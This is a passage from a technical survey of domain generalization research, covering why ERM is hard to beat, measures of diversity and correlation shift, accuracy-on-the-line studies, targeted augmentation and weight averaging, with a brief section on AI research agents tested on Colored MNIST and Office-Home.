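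This lead is still larger than any in the July 2020 table. MESSI has four extra weights to set, so an equal training schedule does not guarantee equal tuning. It also takes about 12 times as long to train as ERM on a ResNet-50.

Other improvements don't use domain labels. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) propose GENIE, an optimizer (the procedure that updates a network's parameters during training). It evens out the parameters' contributions to generalization so that a few don't dominate. They report that it consistently beat established optimizers on DomainBed's five non-digit datasets. But GENIE can minimize the same average loss as ERM, so a gain from it would be an improvement to ordinary training.

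### AI research agents on Colored MNIST

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six AI research agents could improve on standard baselines, including on two DomainBed datasets. Each agent uses a language model to propose a code change, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. The agents had three runs per task, with 100 experiments per run. They saw only validation results, and the benchmark then ran a single test on the version with the best validation score.

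| Agent | Gain on Colored MNIST, in points | Gain on Office-Home, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| OpenEvolve | 24.2 | 1.3 |
| AIDE | 23.1 | 1.1 |
| AIRA | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Autoresearch | 6.7 | 0.5 |

The large gains on Colored MNIST are easy to achieve because ERM does so badly there. When the domain with reversed colours is held out, ERM scores about 10%, so random guessing, at 50%, would gain 40 points. If the agents' baseline was similar, even the best average gain would leave accuracy at about 35%. An agent that recognised the dataset could also have made the images grey, which gave Arjovsky and colleagues an accuracy of 73%.

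The results varied so much between runs that the ranking of the top four agents means little. For The AI Scientist v2, the spread over the three runs was 18 points. Zou and colleagues also score results below the baseline as zero, which can raise the averages.

On Office-Home, the agents gained about as much as the better specialised methods did in DomainBed. All the agents used the language model GPT-5.4, so the results don't show what agents built on newer models could do.

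An earlier version of the benchmark, from February 2026, is less informative about new domains because Zou and colleagues scored an agent by its best test result over all its attempts, which amounts to oracle selection.

### Why ERM is hard to beat

One explanation is that penalties make a network *underfit*, meaning that it fails to learn even the training data well. On OGB-MolPCBA, the molecule dataset in WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that CORAL and IRM fitted the training molecules much less well than ERM did. The domains in this dataset are molecular scaffolds, and they are also tiny. Its 437,929 molecules have 120,084 different scaffolds, so there is little data for comparing scaffolds.

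Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect on PACS. When they matched features between every pair of training domains in their network with experts, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.1%. But underfitting explains only why a method does worse than ERM. Weakening the penalty should remove the underfitting, so we would expect a useful method to beat ERM at some intermediate strength.

Specialised methods may fail to beat ERM because there are too few domains to identify what is invariant. With three training domains, a misleading feature can easily have the same relation to the label in all of them, and then no penalty can rule it out. If this were the main problem, specialised methods should do well on datasets with many domains. In WILDS, iWildCam has 243 training cameras, yet CORAL beats ERM by only 1.8 points and IRM trails it by 15.9. On RxRx1, which has 33 training batches, both do worse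 than ERM. Koh and colleagues still hope that future methods will make better use of so many domains.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that additional domains can do harm. Each domain adds a constraint on the features, and they prove that the best features satisfying all the constraints can't carry more information about the label than the best features did before the domain was added, and may carry less. They tested this on rotated and coloured digits by adding training domains while keeping the total amount of data fixed. CORAL's accuracy rose and then fell, ending 2.6 points below its peak with a weak penalty and 7.9 points below with a penalty 500 times as strong.

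The theorem doesn't show that accuracy on a new domain must fall, because invariance methods are supposed to discard information that is useful only in some domains. In the experiment, each domain also had fewer examples as the number of domains grew. That may be why MESSI, which doesn't match all domains with one another, also lost 1.9 points from its peak.

A different explanation is that ERM already learns good enough features, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They conclude that the bottleneck is the final linear classifier, and that refitting only this layer on a little labelled data from the test domain works very well. If so, CORAL, DANN and IRM are designed to improve a part of the network that already works. However, because refitting requires test labels, it shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not that a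 developer could find the right classifier without those labels.

In *Finding Lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) prove an upper bound on the error in unseen domains that depends on the training error and on the model's complexity, which is roughly how easily it could fit random labels. They suspect that specialised methods help or hurt mainly by changing the balance between these two, whatever the methods were designed to do. If so, a developer could get the same benefit from ERM by limiting the model's complexity, using the limit that works best when each training domain is held out in turn.

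An upper bound doesn't show which of two methods has the lower actual error, so the case for this account depends mostly on experiments. The advice about validation also fits poorly with the July 2020 results, where ERM had a lower average accuracy with validation on left-out domains than with training-domain validation. Most of that difference came from Colored MNIST, however.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point to the strength of modern ordinary training. They describe data augmentation as a way of removing features, and they gave every method the same augmentation, so there may have been fewer misleading features left for a penalty to remove. But augmentation added less than a point to ERM's average in the published version, so it probably explains only a small part of the finding.

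Finally, a method may enforce the wrong kind of invariance. Behnam and Wang argue that the right kind depends on how the data arose, and that enforcing the wrong one discards useful information. They tested whether the features SaCRL learned on PACS had any of three invariances: the one CORAL and DANN assume, the one class-conditional DANN assumes, and the one IRM assumes. None was exact, whichever domain they held out. An approximate invariance could still be useful, but only on a dataset with the kind of shift the method was designed for.

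## Whether the datasets contain the shifts the methods were designed for

IRM is designed to make a network ignore features whose relation to the label changes between domains. It can improve accuracy in a new domain only if such a feature exists and the network would otherwise make errors there by relying on it. Among DomainBed's original seven datasets, only Colored MNIST was built to contain such a feature. If the other six don't contain one, IRM's failure to beat ERM on them is weak evidence about how well IRM works.

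### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* distinguishes two kinds of shift. *Diversity shift* is a change in appearance, such as a new hospital using a stain colour that appears on no training slide. *Correlation shift* is a change in what a feature predicts. For example, most dark slides from the training hospitals might have tumours, while most dark slides from the new hospital are healthy.

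Its measures apply to features that don't determine the label, such as colour or background. Write $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ for how often the feature value $z$ occurs in the training and test data. Let $\mathcal S$ be the values that occur in only one of the two and $\mathcal T$ the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

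$D_{\text{div}}$ is the share of examples whose feature value never occurs in the other set, averaged over the training and test sets. $D_{\text{cor}}$ measures how much the label probabilities change for feature values that both sets share. The square root in its formula gives little weight to values that are rare in either set. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose half the digits are red and half green in both sets. In training, 90% of red digits have label 1, but in the test only 10% do. Green digits have the opposite percentages. Both sets have the same mix of colours, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, a total of 1.6, which makes the correlation shift 0.8. If all the test digits were blue instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0, because the two sets would have no colour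 in common.

The two measures can't both be large, because their sum is at most 1. This follows from the inequalities in the paper's proof that each measure is at most 1.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues) estimates them by training a network to tell which domain an image comes from, given the image and its label, and then comparing the distributions of the network's features in the two domains. The paper checks the method on versions of Colored MNIST with known shifts. Where the formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimates are 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, which are slightly low but in the right order.

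Diversity shift is closely related to *covariate shift*, an older term for a change in the inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable linked to both the label and some features.

### Where the datasets fall

These are some of the estimates in *OoD-Bench*, with standard errors over five runs.

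| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
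| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which few men are blond. Ye and colleagues arranged NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, so that most animals in the training data are in forests or on grass and most animals in the test data are on snow or beaches. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet.

The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error is almost as large as the estimate. Diversity shift is still the more plausible description, because Koh and colleagues gave every hospital equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Knowing a patch's hospital therefore does not help a network guess its label.

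The correlation shifts of zero for PACS and Terra Incognita are weak evidence that these datasets lack harmful spurious correlations. The two measures add up to at most 1, so a diversity shift of 0.92 limits correlation shift to at most 0.08. A network trained on images from Terra Incognita's training cameras might learn to associate a certain rock with the label "bobcat", then fail at a new camera without that rock. This harmful spurious correlation is counted as diversity shift. The zero for Office-Home is stronger evidence, because its low diversity shift would have allowed a correlation shift of up to 0.83.

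ImageNet-V2's value of 0.49 suggests that correlation shift also occurs in ordinary photographs that nobody rearranged to produce it. But the dataset has only ten images per class, very few for estimating how features are distributed within a class.

*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, takes a similar view of the older datasets without measuring them. It finds no explicit spurious correlations in DomainBed's datasets apart from Colored MNIST. In FMoW, the satellite dataset in WILDS, building types are distributed differently in Africa than elsewhere, but the test images were taken in different years from the training images and do not reverse that pattern. CelebA contains a spurious correlation but has no unseen domain.

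Benchmark builders also disagree about what a good dataset should contain. *NICO++* (2023) compares datasets by covariate shift and by *concept shift*, a change in the relation between image and label. It presents its own dataset as better because it has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift. That makes sense if concept shift means that the same picture would get different labels in two domains, since no model could then be right in both. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because a digit's shape is equally reliable in every domain.

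### Which methods win on each kind of shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on seven of these datasets, all except DomainNet and ImageNet-V2. They used DomainBed's search procedure but a smaller network, ResNet-18, on every dataset except Colored MNIST. A method scored +1 for each dataset where its accuracy exceeded ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, and −1 for each where it was lower by more than that.

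On the four datasets with mainly diversity shift, RSC and MMD scored +2, and SagNet, which tries to make a network ignore image style, scored +1. On the three with mainly correlation shift, only VREx and Group DRO scored above zero, each with +1. No method scored above zero on both kinds of dataset, so Ye and colleagues recommend testing every method on both.

These scores exaggerate the pattern because they ignore how large each difference is. MMD's +2 comes from gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points on PACS, Office-Home and Camelyon17, and a loss of 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. Over the four datasets, MMD averages 69.7%, ERM 70.5% and RSC 71.1%.

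The evidence on the correlation side comes almost entirely from Colored MNIST:

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

Ye and colleagues chose the models for Colored MNIST and CelebA by oracle selection, which gives IRM and VREx their best chance. Even so, no method beat ERM on CelebA by more than ERM's standard error, and only RSC did on NICO. A lack of correlation shift in the datasets therefore can't be the whole reason specialised methods rarely win, because most of them also failed to win on CelebA and NICO, two photo datasets that have it.

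*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* reports a similar result for medical data with artificially added correlations. Specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance on data where it was reversed. The specialised methods did better, but still much worse than ERM trained on the original data.

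*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for the difference between datasets. The misleading signal in Colored MNIST or CelebA is simple and changes a lot, so a method can isolate it. In most of DomainBed, the shifts are subtle and spread over many features, so a method may be unable to find what it should ignore, even if ignoring it would help.

The amount of training data also matters. In a milder version of Colored MNIST from the same paper, accuracy under the shift with 500 training images was 69.0% for ERM, 72.0% for IRM and 82.0% for a network given only grey images. With 2,000 images, it was 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. Quadrupling the data thus removed most of ERM's disadvantage.

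### Changing one shift at a time

Two real datasets differ in many ways besides their type of shift, so it is hard to say why a method wins on one and loses on the other. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, instead varied the shift within a dataset. They describe each image by its label $y^l$ and another attribute $y^a$, such as colour, and split their joint distribution into two factors:

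$$p(y^l,y^a)=p(y^l\mid y^a)\,p(y^a)$$

A *spurious correlation* changes the first factor. The training set for this shift contained all the images in which label and attribute go together, plus $N$ images from a distribution in which the two are unrelated. The smaller $N$ is, the less evidence the network has that the attribute is unreliable.

The second factor changes in *low-data drift*, where some attribute values are rare in the training set but not in the test set. They kept all training images with the common values and varied the number $N$ of images with the rare values. At $N=0$ the training set contains no images with those values, which they call *unseen data shift*. Most domain generalization benchmarks test this extreme case.

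Ye and colleagues say this study's findings mostly agree with their own. The study's design also lets researchers test how many counterexamples a method needs, which they can't do with a benchmark whose training data is fixed.

*How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) applies a similar idea to Camelyon17. It controls how strongly the hospital predicts the label by selecting which patches to train on. With two hospitals, the strongest setting would take all tumour patches from one and all normal patches from the other. Networks trained with labels lost accuracy on new data as the correlation grew. Networks that learned their features without labels lost less and were the most accurate at the strongest setting, plausibly because they had no labels linking a hospital's colours to tumours.

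### Accuracy on the line

Measures such as diversity shift compare the data in two domains. Another way to study a shift is to train many models and see whether those that do best in the training domains also do best in the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that they usually do, and that when out-of-distribution accuracy was plotted against in-distribution accuracy, the models lay close to a straight line. This held for FMoW and iWildCam from WILDS and for variants of two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, across network designs, hyperparameters, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

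Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern on Terra Incognita. They trained nearly 3,000 models on three camera locations and tested them on the fourth. The correlation between accuracy on the training locations and accuracy on the fourth was 0.89. The correlation was 0.86 when the test data was a large collection of chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system.

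They write the pattern as a condition on every model $f$:

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The slope of the line is set by $a$, and $\epsilon$ is how far a model may be from it. Accuracy can still fall in the new domain when $a$ is positive. With $a=1.5$ and $\epsilon=0$, a model with 93% in-distribution accuracy has 84% in the new domain, and one with 98% has 91%. Both models lose accuracy, but the one that was more accurate in distribution is also more accurate in the new domain.

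Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation on Camelyon17-WILDS. Chance probably contributes, because accuracy at the test hospital varies considerably even between ERM networks that differ only in their random seed.

### Two features, two hospitals

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that relied on a spurious feature to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. The network used the tube as a cue, so it could miss patients who hadn't been treated yet.

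A made-up example shows how such a feature affects the line. Half of the X-rays show a collapsed lung. Judging by the lung's appearance gives the right answer for 80% of the images at every hospital. Judging by the tube gives the right answer for 90% at the training hospitals and 85% at hospital A. Hospital B takes its X-rays before treatment, so none of them shows a tube. A network that relies on tubes calls every patient there healthy and is right half the time. Each of three networks uses the tube for a different share of the images, chosen at random, and the lung for the rest.

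| Images decided by the tube | Training hospitals | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| half | 85% | 82.5% | 65% |
| all | 90% | 85% | 50% |

ERM selects the last network because it has the highest accuracy on the training data. This is the right choice if A is the test hospital. A method that removed the tube from the network's features would lower accuracy by five points at A but raise it by 30 points at B. The ranking of the networks changes once the tube predicts the label correctly less than 80% of the time, which is the rate for the lung. This can happen without the tube becoming an indicator of healthy lungs.

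Suppose a study includes only networks that use the tube for half of the images but differ in how well they read an image. One reads every image properly and has the accuracies in the middle row. Another guesses on half of the images, which gives 67.5% at the training hospitals and 57.5% at hospital B. Higher accuracy at the training hospitals still goes with higher accuracy at hospital B. The researchers would miss the network that ignores the tube, although it is more accurate at hospital B than both of theirs.

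### Inverse correlations in real data

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) showed that falling lines occur in real data as well as in worst-case theory. In such cases a developer has to give up some in-distribution accuracy to do best in the new domain. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the discovery to a more diverse selection of models than in earlier studies. This fits the X-ray example, where the line falls only if the networks differ in how much they use the tube.

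Teney and colleagues point out that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are negatively correlated, selecting models by in-distribution accuracy will necessarily miss the models that perform best out of distribution, as happened with training-domain validation on Colored MNIST.

However, a negative correlation doesn't prove that a spurious feature caused it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can be enough to produce a negative correlation.

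### The argument that the benchmarks are misspecified

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use the rising line to argue that most benchmarks can't test what researchers use them to test. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A spurious feature improves accuracy in the training domains, so models that use it more tend to have higher in-distribution accuracy.
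2. If the feature misled models in the test domain, those models would do worse there, and the benchmark would not show a strongly rising line.
3. Most benchmarks do show one.
4. Their test domains therefore don't penalize models for using spurious features, and a method that removes such features has nothing to gain.

They call such benchmarks *misspecified* for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. An earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a sufficient condition for a good test: in the new domain, the non-causal feature's correlation with the label reverses or becomes sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Hospital B meets this condition, but hospital A does not.

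Most of the widely used datasets they checked, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, had a rising line. According to Stanford HAI, they did find spurious correlations in CivilComments, the dataset of online comments. This fits the earlier results, in which Group DRO gained more over ERM on CivilComments than on any other WILDS dataset.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is the weakest, because models can also lie on a rising line if they all rely on the spurious feature to a similar degree. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, far more than earlier studies, and varied the network design, pretraining, starting weights and hyperparameters. But none of these variations was designed to make a network ignore a particular feature. A rising line is therefore good evidence that ordinary improvements carry over to the new domain, but weaker evidence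 that removing a feature would not help.

For new benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for *natural interventions*, events such as a pandemic that change how features relate to labels without a researcher rearranging the data. They also advise against averaging results over datasets, since a single average can include both datasets where a spurious feature helps and datasets where it hurts.

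### The reply that most real shifts look like this

Researchers have often instead read the rising line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, which would make a benchmark without reversals realistic. A biologist who sets up a new camera mainly wants to know which network will work there. If the network that is most accurate at the old cameras is usually also the most accurate at the new one, ERM's success on iWildCam is useful information.

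The reply is right that if hospital A is typical, ERM is a good choice for most hospitals, whatever its weaknesses at hospital B. But the benchmarks can't establish that hospital A is typical, because their datasets weren't sampled at random from the shifts that developers encounter. A rare failure may also matter more than a common small gain, as when a network misses untreated patients.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also argue that accuracy on a whole test set can rise with in-distribution accuracy while accuracy on part of the test set falls. They recorded which test images each model classified correctly, then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. They used different models to find the subset and to test it, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of the models used in the search.

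On Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.77 for a selected subset of 1,000 of the 6,122 test images, compared with 0.89 for all of them. The selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest look more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight. The table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | All examples | Largest subset with a falling line |
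| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 5" | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, "hospital 4" | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

Judging by their patch counts, the two Camelyon17 rows cover two of the three hospitals that WILDS uses for training. The official validation and test hospitals have far fewer patches, so the rows don't cover them and aren't direct evidence about the official test score.

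The search selects images that fit the hypothesis, so it is not surprising that it finds such a subset. Randomly chosen subsets kept a strongly positive correlation, so small size alone doesn't produce a negative one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, and they conclude that the subsets are not simply difficult or mislabelled images. This doesn't fully exclude wrong labels. Good networks match wrong labels less often than poor ones do, so mislabelled images can produce a negative correlation, which disappears only when nearly all networks get the images wrong. Wrong labels could plausibly account for much of a subset as small as the one in PACS, but hardly for 55,000 of 71,433 X-rays.

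The team has published the subsets, so other researchers can test IRM or Group DRO on them. They would need to interpret a win over ERM carefully, because the search picks images on which models with high in-distribution accuracy do badly. A method could beat ERM on these images merely by training a network with lower in-distribution accuracy.

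## Augmentation, weight averaging and unlabelled data

Augmentation, weight averaging and training on unlabelled images have raised scores on these benchmarks by more than most penalty methods did, while keeping the training objective close to ERM's. Augmentation changes the training images, and weight averaging combines several versions of a network into one. A gain from any of the three could mean that the method handles new domains in a way ERM can't, or just that researchers hadn't been training ERM as well as they could.

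### New stains and new backgrounds

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) divides the features that vary between domains into two groups. Features in the first group, such as the strength of a hospital's stain, don't help to predict the label in a new domain. Features in the second group do. For example, the habitat around a wildlife camera helps to identify the animal, because wild African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. A *targeted augmentation* randomizes the first group and leaves the second unchanged.

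Colour can mislead a network on Camelyon17-WILDS even though each hospital has as many tumour patches as normal ones. Gao and colleagues found that the two classes differ in average colour at the training hospitals, so a network can partly tell them apart with a colour threshold. Their remedy is *stain colour jitter*, which comes from earlier work in pathology. It changes the estimated amounts of dye instead of the red, green and blue values:

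1. Take the negative logarithm of each pixel's colour values $x$. Light fades exponentially as it passes through more dye, and the logarithm turns this into a simple sum.
2. Multiply by the inverse of a fixed matrix $M$, which records how strongly each of three dyes absorbs each colour. The result $S$ estimates how much of each dye is present.
3. Draw a random $\alpha$ close to 1 and a random $\beta$ close to 0, and replace $S$ by $\alpha S+\beta$. At the strengths Gao and colleagues tried, $\alpha$ differs from 1 by at most 5% to 10%.
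4. Convert the new dye amounts back into colours.

$$S=-\log(x)\,M^{-1}\qquad\qquad x'=\exp\!\big[-(\alpha S+\beta)\,M\big]$$

The patch then looks as if another laboratory had stained it, but the cells keep their shapes.

For iWildCam, they cut the animal out of a photo and paste it onto an empty one. The training set has 48,021 empty photos, and the procedure uses only those from cameras that have also photographed the same species. An elephant therefore gets different trees and lighting but stays in a plausible habitat. These are some of the results, in per cent accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for iWildCam:

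| Training | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, test hospital | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, no augmentation | 89.3 | 65.2 | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| CORAL | 92.3 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixup | 86.9 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 28.9 |
| RandAugment | 94.9 | 75.3 | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 96.7 | 90.5 | 50.2 | 36.5 |

RandAugment applies standard image changes chosen at random from a list. ERM's 65.2% is below the official 70.3%, but stain colour jitter scores 20 points above even the official figure.

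On Camelyon17, the gap between familiar and new hospitals shrinks from 24.1 points to 6.2. On iWildCam it shrinks only from 16.3 to 13.7, because performance at familiar cameras also rises, by more than half as much as at new ones. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that copy-paste lifts a network above the line on which Miller and colleagues' iWildCam models lie, whereas generic augmentations such as RandAugment only move it along the line.

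They also analysed a linear model to explain why a small number of training domains makes such knowledge valuable. Suppose $p$ features vary between domains and only a few of them are useful. With $D$ training domains, and $D$ smaller than $p$, useless features happen to go along with useful ones, and more examples from the same domains can't separate them. Compared with the best linear predictor, ERM's expected extra error in new domains is then at least

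$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

where $C$ is the extra error from ignoring all $p$ features. With the 5 useful and 500 useless features of their simulations, 50 training domains would still leave ERM with at least 90% of $C$. Targeted augmentation removes the useless features, and the extra error then shrinks roughly as $\log D/D$ once there are enough domains for the useful ones. Randomizing all 505 features costs exactly $C$, however many domains there are.

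### Is it fair to use knowledge of the shift?

These augmentations work because their designers already knew what would change between domains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, object that designing them takes expert knowledge and prior analysis of the data, and that the results don't carry over to other datasets. Copy-paste needs a mask for every animal, and stain colour jitter is useless on a dataset without stains. WILDS keeps colour augmentation out of its first leaderboard track for a similar reason.

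Gao and colleagues reply that prior knowledge, which people who work in a field often have, must supply the information that a few training domains can't. Astronomers, for example, can usually label only nearby, bright objects, but want to classify distant, faint ones too. Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, therefore altered each training object's light to look as it would if the object were further away. This raised accuracy on the full range of objects from 61.3% to 67.5%.

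The knowledge doesn't have to be complete either. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, ignoring habitat, macro F1 rose by 4.5 points to 34.7, compared with a gain of 6.3 points when they chose backgrounds by species. Choosing backgrounds from the same country gave 36.7, about the same as choosing by species.

The reply is convincing for a hospital that wants a working detector, but it doesn't make stain colour jitter a general method for unseen domains. Training is still ERM, improved by using a pathologist's knowledge to alter the images, and the jitter doesn't use the hospital labels.

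### Learning the augmentation from data

Some methods try to learn the changes instead of having an expert write them down. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* trains a generative model to transform images from one training domain to another, so that a classifier can learn to give the same answer for both versions. ContriMix, a method for tissue images, learns to separate a patch's content from attributes such as colour and then combines the content of one patch with the attributes of another. Neither needs a formula for how dyes absorb light. But both learn from the variation in the training images, so a classifier could still do badly on images from a new hospital with a very different stain. According to Gao and colleagues, models that transform images between domains alter all the features that vary, including the useful ones.

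Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator (a diffusion model) on labelled patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones from the three Camelyon17 training hospitals. They then trained an ERM classifier on real patches together with generated tumour and normal patches. When they also applied random colour changes, the classifier was 7.7 points more accurate at the test hospital than one trained without augmentation, though some of that gain may come from the colour changes. The evidence for the generator is clearer where labels are scarce. With only 100 or 1,000 labelled patches from each of two training hospitals, generated patches gave higher accuracy at the training hospitals than colour changes alone.

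Wang and colleagues use a fixed procedure that needs neither an expert nor a generator. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each pattern of light and dark, and phases, which give its position. They keep one image's phases and mix in amplitudes from an image in another domain, which changes colour and texture but leaves most shapes in place. They then add some ordinary pixel blending.

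The full method reaches 96.3% on Camelyon17 and a macro F1 of 36.3 on iWildCam, about the same as copy-paste, but it doesn't need masks. However, the network was first pretrained on unlabelled images, which alone gave 91.4% on Camelyon17. Mixing amplitudes raised that to 95.3%, while blending pixels without amplitude mixing lowered it to 69.8%. The method also needs some tuning for each dataset, because the mixing proportions have to be chosen.

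### Averaging the weights of one run

Training changes a network's weights slightly at every step, and a developer normally keeps the weights from a single step. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, average them over many steps of the same run:

1. Train a pretrained network with ERM and track its loss on held-back data from the training domains.
2. Start collecting weights when this validation loss stops falling for a set number of steps.
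3. Save the weights after every step from then on.
4. Stop when the validation loss has risen by a set proportion and stayed there.
5. Average each weight over all the saved steps. The result is one network of the usual size.

Cha and colleagues attribute the benefit to *flat minima*, which are wide regions of weight space where the training loss stays low when the weights change a little. In a narrow minimum, the same change raises the loss steeply. The loss on a new domain depends on the weights in a slightly different way, and a network in the middle of a wide region is more likely to have a low loss there as well. Ordinary training tends to end near the region's edge, and averaging the weights from several such points gives a network closer to the middle. Consistent with this explanation, small random changes to the weights raised the loss on PACS less for SWAD's networks than for ERM's.

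Their theorem is weaker support. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $I$ training domains, it bounds the test loss of weights $\theta$ by

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat L(\theta+\Delta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(P_i,P_{\text{test}})+\text{a term for limited data}$$

The first term is the worst training loss within distance $\gamma$ of the weights, which is low in a flat valley. The second is an average distance between the training domains and the test domain, and it approaches 1 when the domains are easy to tell apart. Photographs and sketches are very easy to tell apart, so on PACS the bound permits almost any loss, even when the valley is very flat.

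Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, simplify the method. They start averaging soon after training begins and include every step, so there is no start or end point to tune:

$$\bar\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s$$

They found that this works as well as SWAD when the network is pretrained. Averaging also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. On Terra Incognita, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy within a run was between 0.03 and 0.30 for ordinary networks, depending on the hidden location, and between 0.52 and 0.90 for averaged ones. Part of this increase may arise only because averaging smooths two curves that both rise during training. Across separately trained networks, the correlation was poor, so validation accuracy is still a bad guide to which run to keep.

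### Combining separate runs

A developer who can't tell which run is best can combine them. An *ensemble of averages* averages the output scores of the weight-averaged networks from several runs and picks the class with the highest score for each image. Arpit and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance. A network's expected loss in a new domain is the loss of the average prediction over many such networks, plus a term for how much individual networks deviate from that average. An ensemble removes most of the second term. Averaging weights has nearly the same effect if the networks' weights are close together, because small differences in opposite directions cancel.

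This explanation also implies a limit. If every ERM network follows colour on Colored MNIST, their average does too.

DiWA, short for diverse weight averaging, averages the weights of networks trained separately from the same pretrained weights. The shared starting point keeps the networks similar enough to average. Networks with different random starts might store the same feature in different places, and averaging would scramble it. DiWA produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one trained with ERM, whereas an ensemble has to run every member on each new image.

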